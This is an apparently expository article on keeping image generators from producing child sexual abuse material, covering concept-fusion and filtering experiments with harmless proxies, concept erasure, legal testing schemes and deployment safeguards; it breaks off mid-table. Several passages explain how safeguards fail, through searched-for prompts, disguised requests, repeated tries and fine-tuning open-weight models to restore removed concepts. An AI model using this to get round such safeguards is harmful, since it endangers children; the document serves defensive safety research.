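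Researchers can use harmless pictures to test the other explanation, concept fusion, which is a model's ability to combine two things it learned separately into an image unlike any it was trained on. Kale and colleagues, the Carnegie Mellon and Thorn team, trained small diffusion models on photographs of celebrities. Some showed blonde people without glasses and others showed people with glasses who were not blonde, but none showed a blonde person wearing glasses. The models still produced images of blonde people wearing glasses.

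How often this happened depended on the number of examples. The team kept about 4,000 pictures of one hair colour and varied the number of pictures with glasses. When 750 pictures had glasses, about 0.1 per cent of the generated images combined the two features. When 1,000 did, 1.5 per cent combined them. This suggests that a developer might prevent fusion by removing enough examples of one concept, even without finding them all.

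The team's second test makes this look less promising. When the researchers steered a model towards combining black hair and glasses, it did so about 9 per cent of the time if its training data included only 64 pictures of glasses, and 27 per cent if it included 250. The first test measured how often a model combines features with little steering, while the second is closer to the situation of someone who wants a particular image and keeps trying. These were small models that produced tiny pictures of faces, and nobody knows how the numbers change in a large one.

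Much of the usefulness of image generators also comes from fusion. A model that could only reproduce combinations from its training data could not draw a giraffe in a library. Kale and colleagues suggest designing models that cannot combine a few dangerous pairs of concepts but can combine everything else, but list this as an open problem. Until someone solves it, a developer that wants to prevent the fusion of a dangerous pair has to remove one of the two concepts.

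### A test of filtering out children

Thorn's framework would keep pictures of children out of training sets that contain adult pornography, but nobody had tested whether that works until late 2025. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) built detectors, filtered two datasets and trained image models from scratch on what was left.

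They began by defining what it would mean for a filter to work, using a security game, a device from cryptography. The game has two players, a developer who supplies a model and an adversary who wants a certain kind of image, and one round goes as follows:

1. The adversary alters the model, or leaves it as it is.
2. The adversary chooses a prompt and the random noise from which the model starts.
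3. The model generates an image.
4. A judge decides whether the image has the properties the adversary wanted. If it does, the adversary wins.

The judge can apply strict or loose criteria. An adversary might want any image in the category, only a realistic one, or one that shows a particular child.

Developers cannot test every possible prompt, so they cannot prove that an adversary will never succeed. Creţu and colleagues instead measure how many tries an adversary needs to succeed. If the probability of success on one try is r, the probability of failure is 1−r. If the tries are independent, the probability of failing n times in a row is (1−r)^n, so the probability of at least one success in n tries is 1−(1−r)^n.

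Suppose an unfiltered model gives the adversary what they want half the time, so r is 0.5. Four tries give a 93.75 per cent chance of at least one success and five give about 97 per cent, so the adversary needs five to pass 95 per cent. Now suppose a filter cuts r to 0.05. The developer could truthfully announce a 90 per cent reduction in harmful output, but the adversary could still pass 95 per cent with 59 tries, which would take several minutes at a few seconds per image.

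When the success rate r is small, the number of tries needed is roughly three divided by r. At a rate of one in a thousand, an adversary would need about 3,000 tries, which would take a home computer just over four hours at five seconds per image. Creţu and colleagues suggest that a developer might aim to hold an adversary off for about twenty years. At the same speed, that would require r to fall to about one in 42 million. Nobody could confirm a rate that low by generating sample images and counting the failures.

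The calculation is less discouraging for a closed service, where the provider has a chance to notice each of the 3,000 suspicious requests. It also suggests that a regulator should ask how many tries are needed for a 95 per cent chance of success. That number could supply the failure rate that Australia's standard lacks, whereas a percentage reduction alone is a poor measure of how much harder the tool has become to misuse.

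### Finding every child in a dataset

To remove pictures of children, a developer first has to find them. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automated methods for doing this. Some estimated the age of each face, some used an AI model to check whether a picture contained a child, and others used only the caption. The researchers checked the results against hand-labelled pictures. They counted drawings and partly visible bodies as well as photographs, since a model can learn a child's shape from any of them.

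The best methods for each kind of evidence performed as follows on about 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, a public collection of captioned images:

| What the method examined | Share of child images found | Share of other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

The best method flagged a picture if either an AI model's answer or a match from a list of 556 words for children indicated a child. It matched the listed words even inside longer ones, so "brat" also matched "celebration". That helps explain why the method wrongly flagged more than a third of the pictures without children.

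Training sets are so large that a method with a detection rate of 93.9 per cent would still miss many pictures of children. In a collection of two billion pictures of which 7 per cent show children, roughly the proportion in CC3M, it would miss about 8.5 million. It would also remove many harmless pictures. On CC3M it removed 27.2 per cent of all the pictures, and by the researchers' own figures about three in four of those showed no child.

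More accurate detection also takes more time and money. The most accurate method took 7.5 seconds per picture on the researchers' second dataset. At that speed, checking two billion pictures one after another would take 476 years. A company can run many checks at once, but it has to pay for each one. The researchers settled for a cheaper method on that dataset, which found 87.3 per cent of the child images and missed more than 500,000.

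### What the filtered models could still draw

The team then trained pairs of models, one on a full dataset and one on the filtered version, keeping everything else the same. They did this with CC3M, which has 2.3 million pictures, and with LAION-Face, which has 34 million pictures containing human faces.

Because the law rules out testing with the real target, the researchers used a harmless proxy. The adversary's goal was to generate a picture of a child wearing glasses. "Child" was the concept the researchers had filtered out, and glasses stood in for sexual content, partly because glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and how old the person seems. Paid volunteers rated how confident they were that each picture showed a child wearing glasses.

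Filtering made the task harder, and raters were clearly less confident about pictures from the filtered models. But with ordinary prompts, an adversary needed only 12 tries on the CC3M model for a 95 per cent chance of success, and 9 on the LAION-Face model. For 12 tries, the formula implies a success rate of 22 to 24 per cent per try. When the researchers used software to search for better wording, the number of tries needed fell to 9 and 7 respectively.

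The model trained on more data was easier to misuse, even after filtering. Commercial models are trained on far larger collections, in which the same detector would miss many more pictures of children, so the researchers expect filtering to work less well for them. This expectation is reasonable, but the researchers lacked the computing power to test it.

The children in the pictures also looked older. Their average perceived age rose from about seven and a half in the unfiltered models to about 15 in the filtered ones. After the researchers allowed for differences in picture quality and style, the gap was more than seven years with ordinary prompts and more than six with the automated search. Apparently the filter had removed young children more thoroughly than teenagers, or the models were relying on what they had learned from images of adults. This has some value, since an adversary who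 wanted a picture of a young child would have a harder time than the count of 12 tries suggests. But a 15-year-old is still a child, and teenagers are the usual targets of nudification at school.

Fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children removed most of the protection. Afterwards, one filtered model took one more try than its unfiltered counterpart and the other took no more, although the children still looked about three years older. Filtering also made no measurable difference when the researchers taught the models the face of a specific child actor, but that test used only three children and five raters, so it could have missed a small effect.

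The researchers acknowledge the proxy's limits. A child wearing glasses is a simpler image than one of abuse, and the pictures mostly showed the faces of clothed people. The real combination might be harder for a model to produce than the harmless one, or easier, because adult sexual content is plentiful in uncleaned web data. Nobody can check directly, so the figure of 12 tries is best read as evidence that this kind of filter works poorly, not as a measurement of how poorly it would work in any commercial model.

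### Would a perfect filter work?

To test whether better detectors would solve the problem, Creţu and colleagues used Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon that first appeared after their model's training had ended. The training data was therefore perfectly filtered for Sprigatito, and the model could not have learned the concept.

The researchers prompted the model with the name Sprigatito and with 20 detailed descriptions of the character, several times each, and never got a picture of it. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of Sprigatito, it drew the character wearing glasses in 87 of 100 attempts. They repeated the experiment with a scrambled name, in case "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", had affected the result, and got almost the same result.

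A sufficiently thorough filter might stop people from getting a forbidden image from a closed model through prompts alone, as long as nobody outside the company can fine-tune it. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, users can restore what even a perfect filter removed.

Testing with a Pokémon may also overstate how well perfect filtering would work for children. Nothing in the model's training data closely resembled Sprigatito, whereas a model trained without any images of children would still have been trained on many images of young adults. It might be able to generate a plausible teenager from those, as the filtered models seem to have done.

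### Damage to harmless pictures

Filtering out pictures of children also removes whatever else is in them. The filtered LAION-Face model had more difficulty drawing a playground. LAION-Face includes only pictures in which software detected a human face, and the faces in a playground are mostly children's, so the filter probably removed most of the playgrounds. The CC3M model didn't have this difficulty, because more than half of CC3M's pictures contain no people and enough empty playgrounds remained.

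The effect on adults was less predictable. Both filtered models generated mothers who looked older. On LAION-Face, women and mothers were also more likely to appear as paintings or drawings than as photographs. The researchers also noticed more mothers wearing head coverings, but did not measure this. A developer could easily miss such changes because the standard measure of overall image quality barely changed in most tests.

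The team suspected that false alarms were the cause, so they trained new models with a filter that flagged fewer harmless pictures. The LAION-Face model improved, but the new CC3M model had trouble drawing playgrounds, though the old one had not. A larger dataset would probably leave enough playgrounds for a model to learn from. It would not correct a bias in which mothers or women the filter leaves in the data, because a filter that removes some groups more often than others will do so however large the dataset is.

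### Choosing what to leave out

Besides images of children, a developer could remove sexual content, since the danger comes from combining the two. Some developers have gone further and removed all images of people.

OpenAI trained one version of GLIDE, an early image generator, on data without people. According to Creţu and colleagues, its developers could not get this version to produce any picture of a person, harmful or harmless. This is the clearest success of data filtering so far, at least against prompting, but few customers would want an image generator that cannot draw people.

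The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 filtered sexual content out of the training data instead. LAION's software had scored every picture for how likely it was to be explicit, and the developers left out those with high scores. Any explicit picture that the software scored too low stayed in. Other researchers later showed that the models could still generate explicit images.

| What the developer removes | Intended effect | What else is lost | Result so far |
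|---|---|---|---|
| Known abuse images | The model cannot learn from them directly, but fusion remains possible | Almost nothing | LAION removed 2,236 links from an index of 5.8 billion |
| Children | Nothing to combine with sexual content | Family scenes, some playgrounds, accurate pictures of mothers | At most 12 tries for a 95 per cent chance of the proxy image |
| Sexual content | Nothing to combine with children, and fewer fake nudes of adults | Nude art, medical and educational pictures, lawful adult material | Stable Diffusion 2 still produced explicit images |
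| All people | Neither ingredient is available | Every portrait, crowd and street scene | GLIDE's developers could not prompt it for a person |

Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out images of children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". A child is anyone under 18, even if a picture doesn't always make the person's age clear, whereas people disagree about whether a swimsuit photograph or a Renaissance nude is sexual.

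For most products, though, the case for removing sexual content is stronger than the case for removing images of children. It requires discarding less data. LAION removed about 3 per cent of its index to produce a version without most explicit pictures, while the child filter removed 27 per cent of CC3M. Customers of a general-purpose tool are also less likely to miss pornography than ordinary scenes with children, such as birthday parties.

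Removing sexual content from the training data is also better suited to preventing nudification than removing images of children. When someone uploads a photograph of a classmate, it already shows the child's face and build, so the model only has to add the sexual content. A model that had never seen a child could still do that if it had learned from adult pornography. Creţu and colleagues tested models that generate images from text, so their experiment doesn't cover this case. Nobody appears to have tested a model trained without sexual content as carefully, and the experience with Stable Diffusion 2 suggests that a single automatic score would be too weak a filter.

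A developer can also combine filters. For example, it could match hashes against several hotlines' lists, remove sexual content with a strict threshold, and then remove the pictures of children most likely to contribute to abuse images. Creţu and colleagues propose research to identify those pictures, since a model probably learns much less from a distant figure on a beach than from a portrait. Removing only the pictures that contribute most could considerably reduce the drawbacks of filtering out images of children.

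### Erasing a concept after training

Developers have to filter data before training, but they may learn of a problem only afterwards, as the users of LAION-5B did. Retraining a large model from scratch can be prohibitively expensive. Concept erasure is meant to be a cheaper repair, usually a short period of extra training that makes the model unlearn one concept.

Rohit Gandikota and colleagues described a well-known method in their 2023 paper *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. It uses the small difference between a diffusion model's noise estimates with and without a certain word in the prompt. This difference is how the word influences the picture.

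The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains a second copy to push the other way. Write ε(x) for the original model's noise estimate for a noisy picture x with no prompt, and ε(x, c) for its estimate when the prompt names the concept c. When the second copy receives the prompt c, its training target is:

ε(x) − η · [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

The part in square brackets is the push towards the concept, and the minus sign in front reverses it. The number η sets how strong the reversal is. Suppose the original model's estimate for one point in the picture is 0.40 without the word and 0.55 with it. The push is 0.15, so with η set to 1 the target is 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25. The training software measures the squared difference between the second copy's estimate and this target, adjusts the parameters to reduce it, and repeats this with many noisy pictures. After training, a prompt that names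 the concept steers the model away from it.

This method requires only a word or phrase, not a collection of forbidden pictures, which is useful when the pictures are illegal to possess. It is harder to use for abuse material, however, because the software produces its noisy training pictures by running the model part of the way towards the concept. A developer would need legal advice before doing that with a concept it is not legally allowed to depict. Erasing nudity in general avoids this problem but also removes lawful nudes.

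### Approximate and exact unlearning

Gandikota's method is a form of approximate unlearning. It changes how the model responds to certain prompts, and the developer then tests whether the concept still appears. The method does not guarantee that what the model learned has been removed from its parameters.

Exact unlearning sets a stricter standard, under which the final model must be one that the developer could have obtained by training without the unwanted pictures. Retraining from scratch without them is certain to meet this standard. Dividing the data among several smaller models from the start and combining their outputs reduces the retraining needed, because the developer has to retrain only the model that was trained on the unwanted picture. This approach is awkward for image generators because their quality depends on learning from a very large collection at once.

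Kale and colleagues argue that abuse material calls for exact unlearning, because only that guarantees that the images have no influence on what the model produces. Their argument is persuasive about what a company owes survivors whose images it used, but exact unlearning would not be enough to prevent new abuse images. A model that had exactly unlearned every abuse picture would be the same as one trained on perfectly cleaned data, and it could still combine ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography. To prevent this through exact unlearning, the developer would also have to unlearn one of those two categories, and would face all the difficulties of filtering again.

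### How long erasure lasts

A user can defeat approximate erasure without changing the model. The extra training reverses the effect of certain words, but a model can usually produce a similar picture in many ways, some of which don't depend on those words. In their 2026 review of the field, Kale and colleagues conclude that concept erasure remains vulnerable to prompts deliberately searched for to defeat it, and that its guarantees are only probabilistic. A developer that tests an erased model with obvious prompts will therefore tend to overestimate how well the erasure worked.

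Further training is a greater threat, because it easily reverses a developer's protective training. Some of the evidence comes from language models. In 2025, Hu, Fu and colleagues found that additional training on harmless material could bring back knowledge that a model had supposedly unlearned. Many unlearning methods seem to hide knowledge rather than remove it.

Stronger erasure would not entirely solve this. The Sprigatito experiment in effect tested perfect erasure, because the model had no trace of the concept, and fine-tuning still succeeded. Some researchers are trying to build models that lose their general abilities when somebody retrains them for a forbidden purpose. Nobody has yet shown that this can block training on children and sexual content together while allowing training on either one alone, and many of the methods require the developer to work with the forbidden material.

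The evidence from text is more encouraging. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that filtering dangerous biology out of a language model's training data made the model considerably harder to tamper with later. Filtering may work better there because the model has more to relearn. Dangerous biology is a large body of connected facts, whereas a model that can already draw people needs relatively few pictures to learn a new kind of person. If so, filtering will do less for open-weight image models than the text results suggest.

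Erasure is most useful to a provider that keeps its model on its own computers. If such a provider discovers abuse images in its training data, it can deploy an altered model within days, then watch for prompts that get around the change while it retrains properly. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version just as quickly, but anyone who has a copy of the old one can keep using it.

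## Testing a model when the harmful output is illegal to produce

A developer that has filtered its training data or erased a concept from its model still has to find out whether the model can produce abuse images. Prompting the model for such images would test this directly, but doing so is a crime in most countries, even for a company that only wants to fix its model. A developer with a legal duty to test before release may therefore need evidence that it cannot lawfully collect directly.

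### Who may hold, train on or generate abuse material

Kale and colleagues set out who may do what, mainly under American law:

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold abuse material | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Use hashes of it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train software on it | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
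| Generate it | No | No | No | Yes |

A platform that finds abuse images on its own service can in some cases convert them into embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise what a picture shows, and train a detector on those. It needs a partnership with a hotline or the police to work with the images themselves. Hotlines can give outside organisations limited, secure access for building detection software. But a hotline such as NCMEC, though allowed to store real abuse images, is not allowed to generate new ones to test a model. The police are allowed to, but they may lack the money or technical skill.

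Other dangerous subjects are easier to test. A developer worried about malware can lawfully write some and train a model to recognise it. Restrictions on medical records and state secrets concern who may see them, and nobody needs to create new ones to test a model.

American law on synthetic images is less settled than the table suggests. Creţu and colleagues note that the legal status of some AI-generated material is still debated, and *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes a divide between American and British law. A company operating in both countries has to plan for the stricter rule.

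According to Kale and colleagues, some developers respond by testing harmless stand-ins, while others avoid such testing. They also read the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Nine had a model card, and only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora video models reported any evaluation for child sexual abuse material. The other companies may have run tests without reporting them, but a regulator couldn't tell from the documents.

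### Testing the ingredients separately

Since a model can create abuse images through concept fusion, a tester can begin by checking for the two concepts separately. The tester asks for ordinary pictures of clothed children in various settings and styles. In a separate session, they ask for nude or sexual pictures of adults, where that is lawful. The tester never combines the two in a prompt.

If the model can't produce one of the elements, prompting alone is unlikely to produce the combination. If it can produce both, the developer should assume that it can combine them, although the test doesn't show how easily. The method is therefore better at identifying possible risk than at showing that a model is safe. It would flag almost any general-purpose model that can draw adult nudity, however good the product's safeguards are.

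A developer can use lawful tests to assess the risk that a photo editor will produce sexual images of children. It can use photographs of consenting adults to check whether the tool undresses people. The developer can then check whether the tool recognises children by temporarily setting it to refuse a harmless edit, such as adding a hat, whenever the photograph shows a child. If the editor undresses adults and fails to recognise one child in ten, the developer has enough evidence to keep the feature switched off.

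### Proxy concepts

Testing with a proxy concept goes further, because it tests the combination itself:

1. The tester chooses two harmless concepts that a model could learn separately and then combine.
2. The developer applies its safeguard to this pair as it would to the real one, for example by filtering one of the concepts out of the training data.
3. The tester tries to get the combination, first with ordinary prompts, then with software that searches for better ones, and finally after fine-tuning the model.
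4. The tester counts the tries needed and compares the result with an unprotected model.

The experiment with children wearing glasses followed this pattern. A failure like that is strong evidence against a safeguard, because there is no reason to trust a method to block the illegal combination if it can't block a harmless one.

A pass on a proxy test is weaker evidence. A model may have learned from far more, or far fewer, examples of children and adult pornography than of the proxy concepts, which changes how easily it combines them. A commercial generator's filters also detect sexual content and won't flag a proxy such as a pair of glasses, so the developer has to build a substitute filter for the test, which may be easier or harder to evade. Kale and colleagues warn that testers' prompts may not resemble what offenders type.

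A developer that chooses its own proxy tests can choose easy ones. A regulator could prescribe several and keep some secret until the testing takes place. Someone would still need to establish how well the proxies predict the result of testing directly for the illegal output, and only a body legally allowed to run both kinds of test could do that.

### Audits that produce no image

An auditor can stop a diffusion model partway through removing the noise and look for signs of a concept in the intermediate data. Kale and colleagues recommend research on such audits and cite a method that Yuan and colleagues published in 2025 for checking large numbers of shared models. Another approach, mechanistic interpretability, involves examining the trained parameters to find the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. In principle, this could reveal a capability without anyone using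 it.

Such audits would spare staff from seeing the images and could help a hosting site that receives thousands of models. But Kale and colleagues describe using interpretability to look for this capability as unexplored. Researchers would first have to test an audit on models known to have the capability, and seeking out models trained on abuse material could put them at legal risk. An audit may also find nothing because it missed the form in which the model stores the concept. For now, these methods are more promising for deciding which models need a closer look than for declaring a model safe.

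Stopping image generation early may not keep the auditor within the law either. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in its rules on court orders to delete images, counts stored data as a photograph if it is "capable of conversion into a photograph". The older British law on indecent photographs of children has a similar definition. A half-finished picture that a computer could complete in a second might well meet that definition.

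### Britain's authorised testers

In November 2025, the British government decided to let selected organisations test whether AI models can generate actual child sexual abuse images. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that the law blocked companies from such testing or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed. The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests of tools suspected of being abuse-image generators. The government widened that power to cover AI models generally, as well as extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent.

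The UK's Crime and Policing Bill received royal assent on 29 April 2026, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Bill 2025*. Section 111 of the Act lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to listed offences, including making or possessing indecent images of children. Testers may investigate whether someone has made or adapted a tool to create prohibited material, or test whether people could use one to do so.

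The Act doesn't specify what kinds of organisation qualify. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) mentions AI developers and charities such as the IWF, and the memorandum adds government departments. A developer knows its own model best, but Kale and colleagues want assurance that product deadlines don't influence these assessments, which is a good reason for outside bodies to carry out at least some of them.

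The government promised that a group of experts would help design safeguards to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and support researchers' wellbeing. In the House of Lords, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards", as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records. The Act is less strict than this promise. It lets the regulations attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they get no vote on who receives an authorisation or on what terms.

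The scheme is meant to cover the whole United Kingdom. The Scottish Parliament's *Third supplementary Legislative Consent Memorandum for the Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) notes that UK ministers must consult the Scottish government about the regulations but don't need its consent. The UK government replied that separate powers could lead to different criteria and safeguards, and leave testers unsure of the law.

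Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but ministers did not appear to have made any regulations by late August. The section creates no defence by itself, so a British developer that generates an abuse image as a test still risks prosecution until there are regulations and the tester has an authorisation.

The Act also does not require anyone to test models, and a voluntary scheme will mostly attract companies that already take the problem seriously. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked what effect a legal requirement to test would have. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan pointed to the bill and said that "no option is off the table", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners had already argued that the government needed to do more.

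### A safe harbour in the United States

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from liability if they meet set conditions. Kale and colleagues ask American policymakers to create a similar route, through which "vetted institutions" could securely evaluate models for this capability. The law would have to let named testers generate the material for a defined purpose, as the British power does. Giving testers the same rights as American hotlines would not be enough, because hotlines are not allowed to generate the material either.

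The proposal doesn't specify whether a developer could be vetted to test its own model, and it defers the details of oversight, though Kale and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme would need careful rules to prevent misuse and leaks. They also want lawmakers to require a child-safety risk assessment before any AI system is deployed. Developers would have to rely on proxies for these assessments unless the law also protected testers. Protecting testers without requiring assessments would leave testing voluntary, as it is in Britain.

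### The harm that testing can do

Every successful direct test creates a new abuse image. The image may resemble a real child, particularly if the model was trained on pictures of survivors, and somebody could leak it. Viewing these images can also cause trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder. Software can write many of the prompts and blur the results, but Kale and colleagues argue that image generators respond so unpredictably to unusual prompts that thorough testing still needs people.

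No one can rely on an untested safeguard. Offenders will try to get round it as soon as the model is released, and they will keep any images they produce. A developer that has never tried to bypass the safeguard itself may learn of the failure from a hotline, after children have been harmed.

That argument seems to me stronger only when testers keep the number of images very low.

A pass-or-fail test can stop as soon as the model produces one illegal image. Software can check the output before staff see it, and staff can delete the image as soon as they have confirmed the result. Direct tests should also come last, because if lawful tests have already shown that a photo editor undresses people and fails to recognise children, testers would learn nothing more by generating an illegal image.

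Authorised testers could also reduce the need for direct tests elsewhere. They could run the direct test and several proxy tests on a few models, then publish how closely the results matched. If one proxy predicted the direct result well, other developers could use it without creating abuse images. If none did, regulators would know not to give much weight to a pass on a proxy test.

### What a regulator can accept as proof

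No available test can prove that a model lacks the capability. Tests can only put an upper limit on how often a given way of prompting succeeds. Creţu and colleagues explain that the theory of image generators isn't advanced enough for a formal proof either.

If n independent tries all fail, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 failures, that limit is one in a thousand. An offender who gives up after 50 tries would then have at most about a 5 per cent chance of success, but a more persistent one could still succeed. To support the twenty-year target that Creţu and colleagues suggest, a tester would need about 126 million failed tries, and the result would still not cover an offender who found better prompts.

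For a closed service, a regulator can reasonably accept a more limited claim: that competent testers, making a stated number of tries, could not get the material from a particular version. The evidence should include:

- the results for each ingredient, and for proxies that the developer did not choose;
- the number of tries, the methods used to search for prompts, and every failure of the safeguards;
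- a check by an outside body, including a direct test where the law allows one;
- new tests after any significant change to the model or its safeguards.

This is enough for a closed service because the provider can also block a user who keeps trying.

Testing an open-weight model only as released isn't enough, because users can fine-tune it in private. Creţu and colleagues suggest that adapting such a model for abuse should take about as much effort as training one from scratch. Existing safeguards fall far short of that. A regulator should assume that any open-weight model able to generate images of people can be made to produce child sexual abuse material, until its developer shows otherwise in tests that include fine-tuning.

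## Safeguards around the model: uploads, filters, defaults and reporting

No test can prove that a model cannot produce abuse images, so a provider that hosts a model also needs to check what users ask for and what the model produces. These checks run in sequence, and each misses different cases. The boy in the earlier example, who wants to sexualise a classmate's holiday picture, would encounter most of the checks.

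### The account and the uploaded photograph

The boy first needs an account. To decide whether to treat him as an adult or a child, the service may ask for his date of birth, an identity document or a selfie, or estimate his age from how he uses the product. These methods are called age assurance. Anyone can type a false birthday, and an older brother can lend his identity document. Software that estimates age is least useful for people close to the cut-off, where a small error changes the result. ChatGPT uses age prediction to choose between adult and teenage defaults, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*.

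Age assurance could keep the boy out of an adult tool or limit him to a more restricted one. It does not stop an adult from uploading the same picture, so protecting the girl also depends on checking the photograph itself.

A service can check uploads with the same kinds of hash lists and classifiers that developers use on training data. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* says the video company applies both to everything its users supply. These checks are useful even when a user doesn't ask for an image. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation* reports that some users uploaded abuse images to ChatGPT and asked for detailed written descriptions.

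The innocent holiday picture would pass both checks. To protect the girl, the service has to recognise that the photograph shows a child, without a document showing her age. If its software can be wrong by three years in either direction, it may take a 17-year-old for 20. A provider that wants to protect nearly every child therefore has to apply its rule for children to anyone the software estimates to be younger than about 21.

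### The prompt and the model's refusal

Next, a classifier checks the boy's typed instruction. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), its free classifier for developers accepts text and images and returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category of harm. Developers can set their own score threshold for refusing requests. A lower threshold blocks more abuse but also more harmless requests.

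An instruction to change someone's clothes can be harmless with one photograph and abusive with another, so OpenAI's newer image tools analyse the prompt and the upload together. Some users also disguise what they want, and Kale and colleagues describe image generators as particularly vulnerable to this. They count reliable detection of harmful prompts and outputs among the field's unsolved problems, partly because developers have few real examples to learn from. Ella Irwin, then at the image-model developer Stability AI, described the same shortage in Thorn's *A Safety by Design conversation* (2024). Her company had turned to police forces to learn how offenders were using its models.

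The most capable checking models are slow, so OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its reasoning model will assess, according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*. This creates another weakness, because the reasoning model never examines a request that the fast classifier wrongly passes.

If a request gets past the prompt classifier, the image model may still refuse it or produce something harmless instead, because its developer trained it to. This protection depends on the model recognising the request as harmful, so a disguised request that gets past the classifier may get past the model too.

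### The finished picture and what happens afterwards

An output classifier checks the finished picture before the user can see it. It can catch a harmful image however the prompt was worded, but it has to estimate the age of a person who may not exist and determine whether a pose is sexual. Video is harder to check because the content changes from moment to moment. According to *Launching Sora responsibly*, OpenAI checked several frames of each video made with its Sora generator, along with a transcript of the sound. This kind of check can miss something that appears only between the sampled frames.

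The service then adds a provenance mark, which identifies the picture as AI output. One kind, C2PA, is a signed record attached to the file, but a screenshot doesn't copy it. Another kind is a watermark, an invisible pattern in the pixels, which is harder to lose. Neither prevents abuse, but both can help investigators work out whether a child in a picture is real and which tool produced it. But if an offender uses AI to change only the background of a genuine abuse photograph, a mark on the whole file might lead police to dismiss the photograph as synthetic. Kale and colleagues want marks that show which part of a picture AI has altered.

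Logs let the provider connect requests that look innocuous individually. They typically record the account, the prompt, the upload and the result of each check. When an app runs on another company's model, the model's supplier may not be able to tell the app's users apart unless the app sends a scrambled identifier that stays the same for each user. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* makes developers who build on its models responsible for their users' compliance with the law.

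If the service finds abuse material, its staff may send a report to NCMEC's CyberTipline. According to OpenAI, a report may include the material and information about the user and the child, and NCMEC reviews it before sending it to the police. One user or picture can lead to several reports, so the number of reports is not the number of offenders. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* proposes common standards to make reports more useful to investigators, including a consistent way to classify images that may be synthetic.

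### The arithmetic of rare abuse

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is abusive. Its filter catches 99 per cent of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones:

| | Abusive requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| Flagged | 990 | 9,999 |
| Let through | 10 | 9,989,001 |

The filter misses only 10 abusive requests but produces about 10,000 false alarms, so only 9 per cent of its flags are correct. Harmless requests are so much more common than abusive ones that wrongly flagging even a tiny share of them produces more false alarms than there are abusive requests.

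If staff spent one minute on each flag, the service would need 23 people working eight-hour shifts every day. They would mostly look at other people's family pictures, and a reviewer who has just dismissed ten false alarms may dismiss a real case too. If the service reported every flag without review, it would send NCMEC more than 3.6 million false reports a year, over twice the number of AI-related reports NCMEC received from all companies in 2025.

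How much a false alarm harms an ordinary user depends on what the service does with the flag. If an editor refuses to brighten a mother's picture of her toddler in the bath, she loses a minute. Closing her account would do far more harm, and a report to the police could put her under investigation. Some users also trigger false alarms more often than others. A doctor who edits photographs of children's rashes for a textbook may trigger the filter every week, though the average user never does.

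A provider can reduce this harm by requiring stronger evidence before imposing more serious consequences. Suppose a second classifier examines the 10,989 flags, keeps 95 per cent of the correct ones and dismisses 95 per cent of the false ones. About 940 correct flags and 500 false ones remain, so nearly two in three are correct. If the service still refuses every request the first filter flagged, and uses the second classifier only to choose which requests staff review, no additional abusive requests get through, but some offenders would escape investigation.

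Some real services have published comparable figures. When OpenAI released its classifier of child sexual abuse images in November 2026, it estimated that the new tool would flag 48 per cent fewer uploads than its existing one and find about as many abusive images. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) also gives results from early users. At fal, a company that hosts generative models, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. At the video company invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. These results depend on the threshold each company chose and on how common abuse was among its uploads, so they don't show which service is safer. To get the classifier for free, an organisation must have a way to review flagged material and report it to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More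 Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

The table also treats every request as separate, but a determined user keeps trying. If each try has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting past the filter, 299 tries give a 95 per cent chance of success. Improving the filter to catch 99.9 per cent would raise that number to about 3,000. But if the service closes the account after three refusals, the user has only about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding before then, even with the original filter. Closing accounts quickly can therefore protect children more than a much better filter, if the user can't open another account. When a user tries to find abusive material, ChatGPT now gives a warning, deletes the conversation and pauses access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, closure of the account or a report to the authorities.

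### What OpenAI's system cards measure

OpenAI has published unusually detailed results for its image tools. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, describes a test with prompts written to produce forbidden images of many kinds, including violent and sexual ones. OpenAI let the model generate the images, had an AI grader judge each one ten times, and measured how many of the violating images its filters would have caught. It tested the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the system reasons about the request first:

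| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
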